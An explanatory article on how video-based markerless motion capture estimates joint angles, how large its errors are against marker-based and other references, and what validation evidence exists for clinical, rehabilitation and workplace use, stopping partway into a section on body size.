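# Marker-free motion capture in clinics, rehabilitation and workplaces: measurement errors, the people they affect, and the validation needed

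## How does marker-free motion capture turn video into a joint angle?

Marker-free motion capture (usually called markerless motion capture by researchers) measures how a body moves from ordinary video, with nothing attached to the body. Software locates points such as the hip, knee and ankle in each frame and uses them to calculate how far the joints bend. Clinics, rehabilitation services and employers use it for different purposes. Clinics want to know whether a patient's movement is abnormal and why. *A comparison of lower body gait kinematics and kinetics* describes clinical gait analysis (gait is a person's manner of walking) as a process of measuring, identifying the pathology and its likely causes, and then recommending treatment. Rehabilitation staff usually measure the same person repeatedly to look for change, such as a knee that straightens slightly more each month after a stroke.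 Some only want to keep a patient moving through an exercise game, for which rough measurements are enough. Employers want to score the injury risk of a job, so they need a worker's posture at a particular moment, such as how far the trunk bends while lifting a box, and they have to put the camera wherever the workplace has room.

### The marker-based method

Laboratories have measured the same angles for over three decades with marker-based motion capture. An operator sticks reflective markers on the patient's skin, and infrared cameras around the room track them. Each body segment needs at least three markers so that software can calculate its position and orientation in every frame. The patient wears tight or minimal clothing and first stands still for a calibration recording, which the software uses to work out where the markers sit on each segment. Rode, Dunkel and colleagues (2025),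 in *Assessment of monocular human pose estimation models for clinical movement analysis*, used 27 infrared cameras and 46 markers, which two experts placed by hand, to record 25 people doing physical exercises.

Few clinics can afford this. In *OpenCap*, Uhlrich, Falisse and colleagues (2023) estimate that a full movement laboratory requires more than $150,000 of equipment and more than two days of an expert's time per participant. For their own system, which films with two smartphones, they estimate less than $700 and ten minutes of hands-on work. These are the developers' figures, and they cover an analysis of muscle forces as well as joint angles, so the saving on angles alone is probably smaller. The laboratory's cameras also need a dedicated room with controlled lighting. Placing the markers takes time and anatomical skill, and some patients tolerate it badly.

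Markers also shift relative to the bone, however expensive the system, because the skin and fat beneath them slide during movement. Biomechanists call the resulting error soft-tissue artefact. To measure it, researchers film the bones with X-rays from two directions, a method accurate to about 0.3 mm and 0.44 degrees. Wade, Needham and colleagues (2022) report in *Applications and limitations of current markerless motion capture methods* that, in comparisons with this method, marker-based systems misplace joint centres by 9 to 19 mm on average and by up to 30 mm. Rotation errors average 2.2 to 5.5 degrees and reach 14. Both soft-tissue artefact and misplaced markers contribute to these errors.

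Most studies of marker-free systems use marker-based capture as their reference, so a 5-degree disagreement between the two methods does not by itself show which one is wrong. Removing the markers might reduce the artefact, although Wade and colleagues noted that nobody had yet tested this experimentally. A video camera still records skin and clothing rather than bone.

### Planes of movement

A joint angle is meaningful only when its plane is specified. The sagittal plane covers movement seen from the side, such as a knee bending or a thigh swinging forward. The frontal plane covers movement seen from the front, such as a leg swinging outward or a knee collapsing inward. The transverse plane covers rotation seen from above, such as a thigh turning inward about its long axis.

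It takes six numbers to describe a body segment's position and rotation, three for each. Two points, one at each end of the thigh, determine all but the thigh's rotation about its own length, which moves neither end. To measure this rotation, which is in the transverse plane, a system needs a third point on the segment or an assumption in its place.

### Finding the person and the keypoints

Early marker-free systems relied on depth sensors such as Microsoft's Kinect, which had a short range and a low frame rate. According to *Validations and applications of markerless motion capture using OpenCap*, the field moved to ordinary cameras once deep learning had made pose estimation practical. Pose estimation software locates body parts in an image and marks them as points called keypoints. A full system detects the person, finds the keypoints, recovers their positions in three dimensions, fits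 a skeleton to them and calculates the joint angles. Many systems skip some of these steps. Of the 117 validation studies reviewed in *Video-Based Markerless Motion Capture for Clinical and Rehabilitation Biomechanics* (Delaplace, Piche and colleagues, 2026), 73 calculated angles directly from the points, with no further refinement. The review excludes commercial products with undisclosed models.

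Many programs first draw a box around each person and then search for keypoints inside it. If the box cuts off a foot or misses the person, the search produces a poor pose or none. OpenPose, an open-source program, instead finds every knee, hip and shoulder in the image first and then groups them into people. This avoids errors from the box, but grouping is difficult when bodies overlap, as they do when a therapist steadies a patient. Programs can mix people up in laboratories too. Needham, Evans and colleagues (2021) tested three programs in *The accuracy of several pose estimation methods for 3D joint centre localisation*, and the joints detected by one program tended to jump from the participant in the foreground to people in the background.

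Developers train a neural network to find the keypoints using many thousands of photographs in which people have marked the joints by hand. Training adjusts the network until its output is as close as possible to those marks. Most networks then estimate how likely each joint is to be at each pixel, and the software picks the most likely pixel. BlazePose, the network inside Google's MediaPipe toolkit, outputs coordinates directly and runs much faster.

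Either way, the result can be no more accurate than the marks on the training images. The large public image collections recruited annotators from the general population, who probably had no training in anatomy. The hip joint is the hardest to mark because it lies deep under muscle, fat and clothing. A clinician would locate it by feeling for the bony points of the pelvis, which nobody can do in a photograph. Needham and colleagues filmed 15 healthy adults with nine video cameras while a marker-based system recorded the same movements. Depending on the program and the activity, the hip keypoints lay on average 29 to 53 mm from the marker-based hip. Most of this error was in a consistent direction, with all three programs placing the hip too far outward and too low. They also placed the knee 20 to 30 mm too low. The researchers attribute these errors to mislabelled training images, which would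 explain why three different programs erred in the same way. Some of the difference may come from the marker-based system, which estimated the hip centre using a formula based on markers on the pelvis.

Hidden limbs cause a different kind of error. In a side view, one leg covers the other at every step. Annotators for the public collections have to mark hidden joints too, because video games need a complete body. They guess, and the mark for a hidden right knee may end up on the left thigh. Ronchi and Perona (2017), in *Benchmarking and Error Diagnosis in Multi-Instance Pose Estimation*, sorted the errors of the two leading programs of 2016. About 75% of the keypoints fell within the range of disagreement between human annotators. Small displacements were most common at the hips, and confusion of left with right was most common in the legs. An operator can see a left-right exchange on the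 screen and correct it, as researchers had to in several gait studies, but a hip that is always 3 cm too low looks normal.

Keypoints also jitter because many networks process each frame separately. Smoothing the results over time reduces the jitter, but it is based on the assumption that people move smoothly, which is not true of patients with tremor or spasms.

### Recovering the third dimension

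An image from one camera has no depth, and the main families of method differ in how they deal with that.

Two-dimensional analysis runs a program such as OpenPose on video from one camera and calculates joint angles in the flat image, without measuring depth. Delaplace and colleagues counted 47 studies that used this method, more than for any other. The angles are accurate only if the camera points at right angles to the plane of movement. For example, when the thigh is vertical and the knee is bent to 60 degrees, a camera directly to the side shows 60 degrees. A camera 30 degrees further towards the front shows about 56, because the shank's backward reach looks shorter while its height stays the same. A patient who walks in a slight curve produces this error even if the camera stays still. The method cannot measure rotation out of the image plane.

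Lifting still uses a single camera but adds a second network, which converts the two-dimensional keypoints into a three-dimensional pose. MotionBERT, one such network, can process 243 successive frames together, because the movement before and after a frame narrows down the possible poses. MediaPipe also estimates three-dimensional positions, but does so directly from the image in one pass. Different poses can produce the same image. For example, a forearm that looks short may point towards the camera or away from it. The network resolves such cases using patterns in its training data, so its depth output is an estimate based on how other people move. In their tests, Rode and colleagues found that errors in depth were about two to three times as large as errors in the image plane. They advise users to turn the camera so that the angle of interest lies in that plane.

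But single-camera methods are improving quickly. *MetricPose* (2026) adds information about the ground to one camera's view, and on recordings of nine adults its average joint position error came within 3.9 mm of a two-camera system's. The two systems' errors in joint angle may differ by more or less than their errors in position. Other recent systems estimate angles from a single phone, either on a tripod or held by the operator. *Walking Speed and Step Length in Clinical Gait* (2026) cites a direct comparison in which a handheld system estimated joint angles more accurately than the single-phone version of OpenCap.

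With two or more cameras, software can calculate depth by triangulation. Each keypoint in each image defines a line from the camera, and the joint lies where the lines cross. The software needs the position of every camera and the distortion of its lens, which the operator establishes by filming a known pattern. The recordings must also be synchronized. OpenCap, a free system from Stanford University, needs at least two iPhones or iPads and a printed checkerboard. Theia3D, the best-known commercial system, needs at least six cameras, according to *DeepGaitLab*. *Video-based biomechanical analysis captures disease-specific movement signatures of different neuromuscular diseases* used OpenCap with three cameras, but with two where space was short, such as in a clinic hallway.

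In practice the lines never cross exactly. Needham and colleagues discarded lines that were inconsistent with the rest before they calculated the crossing point. This works well for occasional errors, such as swapping left and right in one view, but not for errors that all the views share. If the network places the hip too low in every image, the lines are consistent and cross at a point that is too low. With only two cameras, if a limb is hidden from one of them, the crossing point depends on one good line and one that is a guess.

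Body-mesh fitting, the newest of these methods, fits a digital body surface to the image. The surface is usually a standard model named SMPL, whose shape and posture depend on a limited set of numbers. *Comparison of kinematics and joint moments calculations for lower limbs during gait* describes a commercial example, Pixmotion. Pixmotion finds 25 joints in the images from eight cameras, fits an SMPL body with more than 6,000 surface points, and treats 39 hand-picked points as if they were reflective markers. BioPose does something similar with one camera. A surface shows how a thigh has rotated about its length, which two keypoints cannot. But the surface represents skin, so somebody has to decide which points on it correspond to which bony landmarks. Delaplace and colleagues warn that a mismatch of one to two centimetres can produce 5 to 10 degrees of error in a joint angle. They found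 only four validated studies of mesh fitting, all from 2024 or later.

### From points to a skeleton and an angle

The quickest way to an angle uses three points. Let u be the arrow from the knee to the hip and v the arrow from the knee to the ankle. The angle θ between them follows from

cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

and the knee's flexion is 180 degrees minus θ. Nothing in this formula keeps the thigh the same length from one frame to the next or prevents the knee from bending sideways.

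More elaborate systems therefore fit a model skeleton. The software scales the skeleton to the person, and then, for each frame, searches for the set of joint angles q that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − mᵢ(q)|²

Here xᵢ is the measured position of point i, mᵢ(q) is the position of the same point on the skeleton when its joints have the angles q, and wᵢ is the weight the developer gives that point. Biomechanists call this search inverse kinematics. OpenCap does it with OpenSim, a free program for modelling muscles and bones. The skeleton permits only certain movements at each joint, and these differ between systems. OpenCap's knee can only bend and straighten, whereas the default Theia3D model in *Comparison of Marker- and Markerless-Derived Lower Body Three-Dimensional Gait Kinematics* has two degrees of freedom at the knee. If the skeleton does not permit the knee to move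 sideways, that movement cannot appear in the results, even if the video shows it.

Scaling introduces its own error when the skeleton has average proportions and the person does not, because no set of joint angles lines up all the points. The search then finds the closest fit, and part of the remaining mismatch can become an error in the angles. This affects people with long thighs for their height whenever the software scales the skeleton mainly by height. Adding bodies of other sizes to the training data does not necessarily help. In *Marker Data Enhancement for Markerless Motion Capture*, Falisse, Uhlrich and colleagues (2025) created shorter and taller bodies for OpenCap by scaling each recorded skeleton to between 90% and 110% of its size, which changed its height but not its proportions.

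Having too few keypoints causes larger errors than any of this. COCO, the image collection used to train many pose estimation programs, marks 17 points on the body, and the two hips are the only ones between the shoulders and the knees. The pelvis can tip forward about the line through both hip joints without moving either of them, and the lower back can bend to compensate, so many poses of the skeleton fit the same points equally well. When Falisse and colleagues fitted a skeleton directly to such keypoints, the error averaged 9.6 degrees across the angles they examined and reached 43.1 degrees in the worst one.

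OpenCap addresses this with another network, the marker enhancer, which takes 20 keypoints and outputs the positions of 43 anatomical markers. This reduced the average error on the same movements to 5.3 degrees in the first version and 4.1 in the second. But most of the first version's training data came from treadmill walking, and in simulated tests with unfamiliar movements, such as rolling and push-ups, its average error was 40.4 degrees. Falisse and colleagues retrained it on recordings of 1,176 people doing a much wider range of movements, and the error in those tests fell to 4.1 degrees.

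The episode shows that the network infers the additional markers from the movements of other people, so the inference may fail when a patient moves differently from them. Delaplace and colleagues similarly worry that a network that outputs joint angles directly, if trained on able-bodied movement, may shift an unusual gait towards a typical one and so remove the deviation the clinician is trying to measure.

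### A hip keypoint 3 cm out of place

An error in a keypoint's position can cause an error in the joint angle. Suppose a thigh is 40 cm long and the hip keypoint is 3 cm from the true hip, at right angles to the thigh, while the knee keypoint is correct. The estimated thigh then tilts away from the real one by arctan(3/40), or about 4.3 degrees. If the estimates of the pelvis and shank are correct and the shift lies in the sagittal plane, the hip and knee flexion angles are both wrong by that amount. Three centimetres is at the low end of what Needham and colleagues found at the hip. By a common benchmark for gait analysis, errors above 5 degrees are likely to mislead a clinician, and 4.3 degrees is not far below that.

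The direction of the shift determines which angle is affected. An outward shift tilts the thigh in the frontal plane but not in the sagittal plane (the side view). When a person stands upright, a downward shift runs along the thigh and only makes it look shorter. If the person sits with the thigh horizontal, a downward shift of 3 cm tilts it by the full 4.3 degrees in the sagittal plane. The same shift also causes a larger error in a shorter segment. On a foot that measures 15 cm from ankle to toe keypoint, 3 cm at one end amounts to 11.3 degrees.

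The thigh's estimated tilt also depends on the error in the knee keypoint. If the hip and knee keypoints are both 3 cm out in the same direction, the tilt does not change. If they are 3 cm out in opposite directions, it changes by arctan(6/40), or 8.5 degrees, although the average keypoint error is still 3 cm.

### Why keypoint scores do not guarantee good angles

Computer-vision researchers mostly rank pose estimation programs by the positions of the keypoints. The COCO benchmark gives each keypoint a similarity score of

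exp(−d² / (2s²k²))

where d is the distance between the keypoint and the annotator's mark, s is the size of the person in the image and k is a tolerance for that type of keypoint. A perfect match scores 1. As Ronchi and Perona explain, the tolerance comes from 5,000 images that several people annotated independently: the more they disagreed about a joint, the more lenient the score. This is reasonable for ranking programs. But the score measures agreement with annotators, and a program that faithfully reproduces their misplaced hips loses nothing. It also ignores direction, which the thigh example shows can make the difference between no error and 8.5 degrees. Needham and colleagues saw the consequence when they compared OpenPose with AlphaPose. AlphaPose had the better published scores on COCO and a similar benchmark, yet the two programs performed about equally against markers.

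*OpenCapBench*, by Gozlan, Falisse and colleagues, presents a benchmark that scores the joint angles themselves. It uses recordings of ten people who walked, squatted, stood up from a chair and did drop jumps in front of calibrated cameras. Any pose estimation program can supply the keypoints. The benchmark then triangulates them from two cameras, fits the same OpenSim skeleton and compares twelve angles of the pelvis, legs and lower back with marker-based values.

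In one experiment, researchers retrained three networks without one collection of computer-generated exercise images. On a conventional keypoint test, each network's share of keypoints within tolerance stayed the same to two decimal places. On OpenCapBench, two of the networks' errors grew by 2.2 to 2.9 degrees for forward pelvic tilt, hip flexion and lower-back extension, while the third's changed by at most 1.1 degrees. The two tests used different recordings, so some of the contrast may come from the movements recorded rather than the scoring. Even so, a developer who looked only at the keypoint score would have concluded that the omitted images did not matter.

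The benchmark also shows that having too few keypoints affects some joint angles much more than others. With the HRNet network and the usual sparse keypoints, the typical error was 24.8 degrees for pelvic tilt and 39.1 for extension of the lower back, but only 9.4 for the knee. The researchers then retrained the network to also find 35 anatomical landmarks. The errors for the pelvis and lower back fell to 5.9 and 7.5 degrees, while the knee error hardly changed, at 8.9. The knee already had keypoints on either side, at the hip and ankle, so extra points on the pelvis and trunk helped little. A single accuracy figure for the whole system hides differences this large between joints.

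### How researchers express the error

Validation studies summarise their results with a few standard measures. Suppose two video systems each measure a knee angle five times, while a marker-based system measures it at the same moments. The table gives the differences, video minus markers, in degrees.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Five differences | +2, +6, +3, +5, +4 | −6, −3, 0, +3, +6 |
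| Bias | +4.0 | 0.0 |
| Random error (standard deviation) | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| Root-mean-square error | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Limits of agreement | +0.9 to +7.1 | −9.3 to +9.3 |

Bias is the average difference, the part of the error that goes in the same direction each time. It can affect everyone or only one group of people. Random error is the scatter around that average, and researchers usually give it as a standard deviation. The root-mean-square error combines the two. It is the square root of the average squared difference, so large errors get extra weight. Many papers instead report the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the differences, ignoring their signs. Here it is 4.0 for system A and 3.6 for system B. The limits of agreement are the bias plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall within these limits.

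The two systems have the same root-mean-square error, so a paper that reported only that figure would make them look equally good, but their errors are of different kinds. System A reads about 4 degrees too high every time. If this bias stays constant, it cancels out when a therapist compares this month's reading with last month's. It does not cancel out when someone compares a single reading with a fixed cut-off, and averaging more steps would not help. System B is right on average, so a mean over many steps would come close to the truth if the errors are independent from step to step, but a single reading could be 9 degrees too high or too low.

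Five measurements can illustrate the arithmetic, but estimating real limits of agreement takes far more. Because the limits describe the disagreement between two methods, any soft-tissue artefact in the marker-based readings also widens or shifts them.

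## How accurate are the systems, and on whom were they tested?

In most tests, video and marker-based measurements of how far a leg joint bends, viewed from the side, differ by about 5 to 6 degrees. Their measurements of walking speed and step length are much closer. Few researchers have tested rotation, and most participants have been healthy adults walking in a laboratory.

Delaplace and colleagues published a broad review in September 2026. They searched three databases for studies from January 2015 to February 2026 and kept 117 that compared a video system with an independent reference. About six in ten of these appeared in 2024 or later.

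### Who took part

The 117 studies had a median of 17 participants. About 22 of the studies (19%) included people with a condition such as stroke, Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy or spinal cord injury. Even fewer included children or older adults. More than half of the studies recorded walking, and most of the others recorded running, squats, jump landings or standing up from a chair. Researchers carried out 100 of the studies in laboratories, 16 in clinical movement-analysis rooms, one in a home and none outdoors.

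A test on 17 healthy adults gives a rough average error for people like them. It cannot show whether the error is larger for older women, for example, because it probably included only two or three. Delaplace and colleagues warn against using an error of 5 degrees in healthy adults to predict the error in a patient who walks in a crouch or has one weak side.

Some researchers have worked around the shortage of patients by asking healthy people to imitate them. Alderink and Õunpuu (2025), in *Biomechanics of Human Motion and Its Clinical Applications*, describe an experiment in which Horsak and colleagues used OpenCap to film healthy adults walking normally, in a crouch, with one leg swinging outward, and on their toes. The error averaged 5.8 degrees overall and was largest in the imitated gaits. Healthy people can copy a posture but not spasticity or an unusually shaped foot, so errors in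 real patients may be larger.

### Errors in joint angles

The table gives the median error, in degrees, that Delaplace and colleagues found for each joint and plane, with the number of studies in brackets.

| Joint | Side view (sagittal) | Front view (frontal) | Rotation (transverse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelvis | 5.2 (5) | 4.0 (3) | 3.1 (3) |
| Hip | 5.5 (57) | 4.3 (17) | 5.7 (12) |
| Knee | 5.6 (65) | 4.8 (5) | 5.9 (3) |
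| Ankle | 5.9 (49) | 9.0 (4) | 11.1 (1) |

Only the side-view errors have been measured in many studies, and the results vary widely, with the middle half running from roughly 3 to 8 degrees. For the knee, 65 studies reported the side-view error, 3 reported the rotation error, and 5 reported the front-view error, which is the relevant one when a clinician checks whether the knee collapses inward.

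Delaplace and colleagues say errors are larger outside the side view. Their median errors are larger for the ankle, but slightly smaller for the hip and knee in the front view. However, the front-view results come almost entirely from systems with several cameras, while many of the side-view results come from a single camera. Joints also move less in the front view. In normal walking, the hip moves through about 40 degrees in the side view but only 10 to 15 in the front view, so an error of 4 degrees is a much larger share of the front-view movement.

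Median errors for the leg differed little between methods. They were about 4 to 6 degrees for both two-dimensional analysis from one camera and triangulation from several, and 6 to 7 degrees for single-camera lifting. However, two-dimensional analysis measures only movement in the image plane, so a similar error does not make it a substitute for triangulation.

These medians are approximate. Delaplace and colleagues pooled root-mean-square and mean absolute errors because researchers report different measures, and they did not grade the quality of the studies. They also left out figures for signed bias, so their summary does not separate constant offset from random error in the typical 5 to 6 degrees. Only random error would hide a real improvement between visits, for example in a child's crouched walk.

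### Is an error of 5 degrees acceptable?

Many researchers judge joint-angle errors by three bands from a review of marker-based gait analysis, *The reliability of three-dimensional kinematic gait measurements* by McGinley, Baker and colleagues (2009). Errors of up to 2 degrees are acceptable, errors of 2 to 5 degrees are reasonable but clinicians should allow for them when interpreting results, and errors above 5 degrees are likely to mislead. Of the side-view leg results that Delaplace and colleagues collected, about 6% have errors of up to 2 degrees, 37% have errors of 2 to 5 degrees, and 57% have errors above 5 degrees. About half of the root-mean-square errors exceed 5 degrees, as do about half of the mean absolute errors.

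However, McGinley and colleagues used "error" to mean the variation between repeated measurements of the same person. By that definition, a system that reads every knee 6 degrees too high at every visit has no error. A disagreement between two systems includes such an offset, so it will often be larger than the repeatability figures the bands were designed for. Delaplace and colleagues note that the repeatability of marker-based systems can itself approach 5 degrees outside the side view, and that the acceptable error depends on the clinical question and the size of the deviation. They therefore treat a disagreement of about 5 degrees as a sign that video is not yet as reliable as markers, rather than as proof that it is useless in a clinic.

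Others apply the bands differently. *A comparison of lower body gait kinematics and kinetics* treats differences below 5 degrees between a video system and markers as readily comparable if the curves also have the same shape. Varcin and Boocock (2025), in *The accuracy, validity and reliability of Theia3D markerless motion capture*, use McGinley's bands only for repeatability. For agreement between systems, they use a more lenient scale, on which 3 to 7 degrees is reasonable. A disagreement of 6 degrees is likely to mislead by one review's standard and reasonable by the other's, so readers should check the number as well as the label.

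### Theia3D

Delaplace and colleagues excluded commercial systems such as Theia3D, which is among the most widely used in clinics. Varcin and Boocock reviewed 16 studies of Theia3D, with 303 participants. Of the 123 children, 66 had a diagnosed condition, usually cerebral palsy, and 46 of the 180 adults had a health problem such as knee osteoarthritis. Patients make up more than a third of the participants, a much larger share than in most research on open systems.

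The range of movements tested is still narrow. Ten studies covered walking, five running and three jumping. A few others included squats, stepping down from a platform, walking along a beam or moving small blocks by hand, but none tested lifting at work.

The next table shows the root-mean-square differences, in degrees, between Theia3D and marker-based systems during walking. Each figure or range comes from one or two studies. The two studies in the right-hand column mainly recorded children with cerebral palsy.

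| Movement | Healthy adults | Children with gait disorders |
|---|---|---|
| Hip, side view | 10–11 | 7.7–11.9 |
| Hip, front view | 2.6–3 | 3.9–5 |
| Hip rotation | 6.9–13.6 | 10–13 |
| Knee, side view | about 3–4 | up to 4.8 |
| Knee rotation | 13.2 | 9–10.2 |
| Ankle, side view | 3.4–6.7 | 4.9–6.4 |

Varcin and Boocock rate the evidence as moderate in quality for healthy adults and very low for the children. The two systems' measurements of knee bending agree better than the median for open systems, but their measurements of hip bending agree much worse. The hip curves rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.99, but lie 10 degrees apart, which suggests a constant offset.

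In one study of ten healthy adults, hip rotation curves from video and marker-based systems had a slightly negative correlation during walking, so even the pattern of movement did not match. Hip and knee keypoints alone provide little information about this rotation, but marker-based systems also measure it poorly. McGinley and colleagues found that repeated marker-based measurements often varied most for hip and knee rotation. Varcin and Boocock conclude that researchers need a better reference to determine how accurately video measures rotation.

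### Walking speed and step length

Video is much more reliable for measuring walking speed and step length. Varcin and Boocock report intraclass correlation coefficients, where 1 means perfect agreement, of 0.97 to 0.99 for Theia3D's measurements of walking speed and 0.87 to 0.99 for step length. One of the studies they include, by McGuirk and colleagues, compared Theia3D with a pressure-sensitive walkway for 46 people at six sites, including parks and medical centres. The average difference in speed was 0.01 metres per second or less, with limits of agreement of 0.03 metres per second either way. For step length, the limits were about 2 cm either way.

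The same keypoint error affects a long distance less than an angle. If the software tracks a person over 4 metres and misplaces the body by 3 cm at the start and 3 cm in the opposite direction at the end, the distance, and therefore the speed, is wrong by 1.5%. In the earlier example of a 40 cm thigh, the same two errors caused a tilt of 8.5 degrees.

Short intervals are harder to measure. Agreement between Theia3D and a walkway on the time both feet spend on the ground in each stride ranged from 0.03, close to none, to 0.82. In one study the two differed by 0.07 seconds on average, a large error for an interval that lasts a fraction of a second.

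Delaplace and colleagues consider walking speed, step length and step time ready for clinical monitoring and screening. They would use side-view joint angles to follow broad trends, but not to make decisions that depend on differences smaller than 3 to 5 degrees. They advise against basing clinical decisions on front-view angles, rotation or estimates of force. Only nine of the 117 studies they reviewed checked forces or joint loads against force plates.

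### What a comparison with markers cannot show

About 83% of the studies that Delaplace and colleagues reviewed used marker-based motion capture as the reference, so part of the disagreement between the marker-free and marker-based systems comes from errors in the markers. Rode and colleagues cite knee-bending errors of 3.3 degrees from soft-tissue artefact and 0.9 degrees from misplaced markers for the marker model they used. The soft-tissue error may be larger in bigger bodies.

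A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the errors of the two systems are unrelated, their squares add up to the square of the disagreement. Treat the median knee disagreement of 5.6 degrees as a root-mean-square error. The video system's own error is then

√(5.6² − 3.3² − 0.9²) ≈ 4.4 degrees.

On these assumptions, video's error would fall just inside McGinley's middle band instead of just outside it. But if both systems err in the same direction, for example because both place the hip too far outward, the comparison doesn't capture part of the error and the true figure is higher.

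Researchers can avoid this problem by filming the bones with X-rays or fixing pins into them. Alderink and Õunpuu explain that these methods are rare because they require a laboratory and considerable expertise, and can harm the participant.

The two systems may also define the same joint angle differently. A marker-based system usually measures the pelvis relative to its position when the person stands still, so even someone who naturally stands with the pelvis tipped forward starts at zero. Theia3D aligns everyone's pelvis to the same fixed directions. The two systems can therefore report different hip angles for the same posture, even if both track the body perfectly. Varcin and Boocock think this is the most likely cause of the 10-degree difference at the hip, together with differences between software versions. None of the studies they reviewed appears to have corrected for it.

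Alderink and Õunpuu describe how Wren and colleagues recorded 36 young patients with Theia3D and markers at the same time. Pelvic tilt, hip bending and several rotations differed by more than 6 degrees between the two systems, but all the differences fell below 6 degrees once the average difference was subtracted. A clinic that owns only the video system cannot make this correction for each patient, because it has no marker readings for comparison. It could apply a standard correction, but only if the offset is the same for everyone. It may not be, because in the other study of children, by Wishaupt and colleagues, Theia3D did not adequately track how far pelvic tilt and hip rotation in children with cerebral palsy deviated from normal.

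Software can learn a more elaborate correction. Lorenz, Vereijken and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmarking Framework for Real-Time 3D Pose Estimation in Motor Rehabilitation*, trained a small network on data from 15 people to convert MediaPipe's joint positions to the marker-based definitions. The average distance between the two systems' joints fell by 55 mm, or 57%, so most of the disagreement was consistent enough to correct. The corrected part may include tracking errors that MediaPipe made on all 15 people, as well as differences in how the two systems define joints. Lorenz and colleagues accept that real recordings cannot separate the two.

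Some errors also change with the angle of the joint. *Validation of Single-Camera MediaPipe BlazePose for Knee Joint Angle Measurement* (2026) reports a test in which 15 people held their knees at set angles. The software read about 11 degrees too high when the knee was bent to 30 degrees and about 11 degrees too low at 120, so it would measure the 90-degree change between them as about 68 degrees. Some of this error may have come from people not holding the exact position, but an error that varies with joint angle does not cancel out when measurements from different visits are compared.

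### Markers in the video

In most comparisons, participants wear markers while the video cameras film them, so that the marker-based and marker-free systems record the same steps. The video therefore shows markers, which clinic patients will not be wearing.

Mercier, Cresson and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of markers in training dataset for markerless applications in biomechanics*, tested whether a network can come to depend on visible markers. They trained the HRNet network on laboratory video, which is useful for training because the marker-based system supplies more accurate joint positions than people labelling photographs by hand. They then tested the network on new people, using both the original images and copies in which another program had replaced the markers with realistic skin or clothing.

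The effect was largest for people wearing a marker harness next to the knee. In a network with no earlier training in pose estimation, the median knee error rose from 3.3 to 17.3 pixels when the harness was no longer visible. The network had apparently learned to find the harness instead of the knee. With earlier training on COCO, whose photographs show no markers, the knee error rose less, by 40%, from 2.5 to 3.4 pixels. With small separate markers, the error across all joints rose by about 54% without the earlier training and 12% with it. The hip error changed least, probably because clothing often covered the markers there.

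Mercier and colleagues tested only one network, on ten people per marker type, all healthy and with fairly low body fat. The erased patches may also have caused errors that bare skin would not. Even so, the increase at the knee after COCO training is large enough to matter for validation.

A test can overstate a system's accuracy if the developer trained the network on video with visible markers and the test participants also wear them. This is unlikely to affect programs trained only on everyday photographs, such as the standard version of OpenPose, because they could not have learned to use markers to locate joints. It is harder to tell with commercial systems. Theia3D's training images reportedly show people "in the wild", but Varcin and Boocock found little published detail about them. Researchers can check any system by filming the same people again without markers and seeing whether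 the joint angles change.

Markers can also make a marker-free system seem less accurate than it is. *Concurrent Validity of Motion Parameters* (2024) reports that markers on the lower leg caused a depth-camera system to detect the leg's shape incorrectly in a few recordings. The ankle angles in those recordings were less accurate, and the problem did not occur without markers.

Francia, Donno and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent Validation of a Multi-Camera Markerless Motion Capture System Against Inertial Sensors*, compared another commercial system, CapturyStudio, with body-worn motion sensors instead of markers, partly because the sensors change a person's appearance less. In ten healthy adults, the median disagreement was about 12 degrees at the elbow and below 8 at the shoulder, hip and knee. Like markers, the sensors are an imperfect reference, and they can be wrong by 1 to 5 degrees.

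### Compared with what clinics do now

Few patients have access to a movement laboratory, so for most of them the realistic alternative to video software is a therapist watching them move. Brunnekreef, van Uden and colleagues (2005), in *Reliability of videotaped observational gait analysis in patients with orthopedic impairments*, summarise earlier research as showing moderate reliability when clinicians judge walking by eye. Matsuzaka, Wagatsuma and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Observational Gait Analysis by Physical Therapists*, write that its reliability is generally considered "poor or moderate", though they attribute this partly to weak study designs. *The level of skills involved in an observation-based gait analysis* (2024) cites Saleh and colleagues, who found that clinicians watching people walk on artificial legs noticed only 22% of the deviations that a biomechanical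 analysis had predicted.

Therapists can also measure joint angles with a goniometer, a hinged ruler held against the limb. According to *Concurrent Validity and Agreement of Viewpoint-Dependent Markerless Motion Tracking in Upper-Limb Assessment* (2026), two goniometer readings must differ by at least 11 to 16 degrees to be meaningful when the same clinician takes both, and by at least 14 to 24 degrees when different clinicians take them.

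Video compares well because its readings are repeatable. It needs no markers, and inconsistent marker placement is one of the main reasons that marker-based readings vary between sessions. In two studies of Theia3D, joint angles during walking varied between sessions by an average of 1.5 degrees in one and 2.8 degrees in the other. A change must therefore exceed roughly 4 to 8 degrees before a clinician can be confident that it is real, because the usual formula sets the threshold at about 2.8 times the variation. If the goniometer figures rest on the same formula, Theia3D can detect changes about half as large. One of the two studies also found less variation between sessions than researchers had published for marker-based systems. But the two studies included only 8 and 10 people, and Varcin and Boocock rate the evidence on repeatability as low in quality. A system can also make the same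 error at every visit, so repeatability does not make a single reading accurate enough for a diagnosis.

Theia3D's result, obtained with eight cameras, does not carry over to cheaper set-ups either. In Horsak and colleagues' experiments, OpenCap's measurements varied 7 to 22% more from one walk to the next than those made with markers. Single-camera results range from excellent to unusable. In *Markerless On-Device Detection of Compensatory Movement Patterns in Upper-Limb Rehabilitation Exercises* (2026), the median error against a body-worn sensor was 2.2 degrees, for healthy adults and angles of up to 62 degrees. The study that gives the goniometer figures also compared single-camera arm tracking with markers. The error was 9 to 11 degrees when people raised an arm sideways, 24 to 31 when they bent an elbow and 30 to 46 when they turned a forearm.

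## Do errors depend on body size, sex, age, skin tone or clothing?

An average error can hide a group of people for whom a system works much worse. Only a few small studies have measured such a gap for body size, and their results partly contradict each other. Marker-based systems are also less reliable on larger bodies. In photographs, the better pose estimation programs find keypoints about equally well whatever a person's skin tone, sex or age, but the scores are too coarse to show whether joint angles would be equally accurate. Loose clothing and pregnancy can hide the points the software looks for, so they probably increase the error, but it is uncertain by how much.

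### Larger bodies in jumps and chair rises

Most of these studies describe body size by body mass index (BMI), a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. Doctors usually class a BMI of 30 or more as obesity. BMI does not distinguish fat from muscle or show where on the body the tissue lies, though both the type of tissue and its location affect how a person looks on camera.

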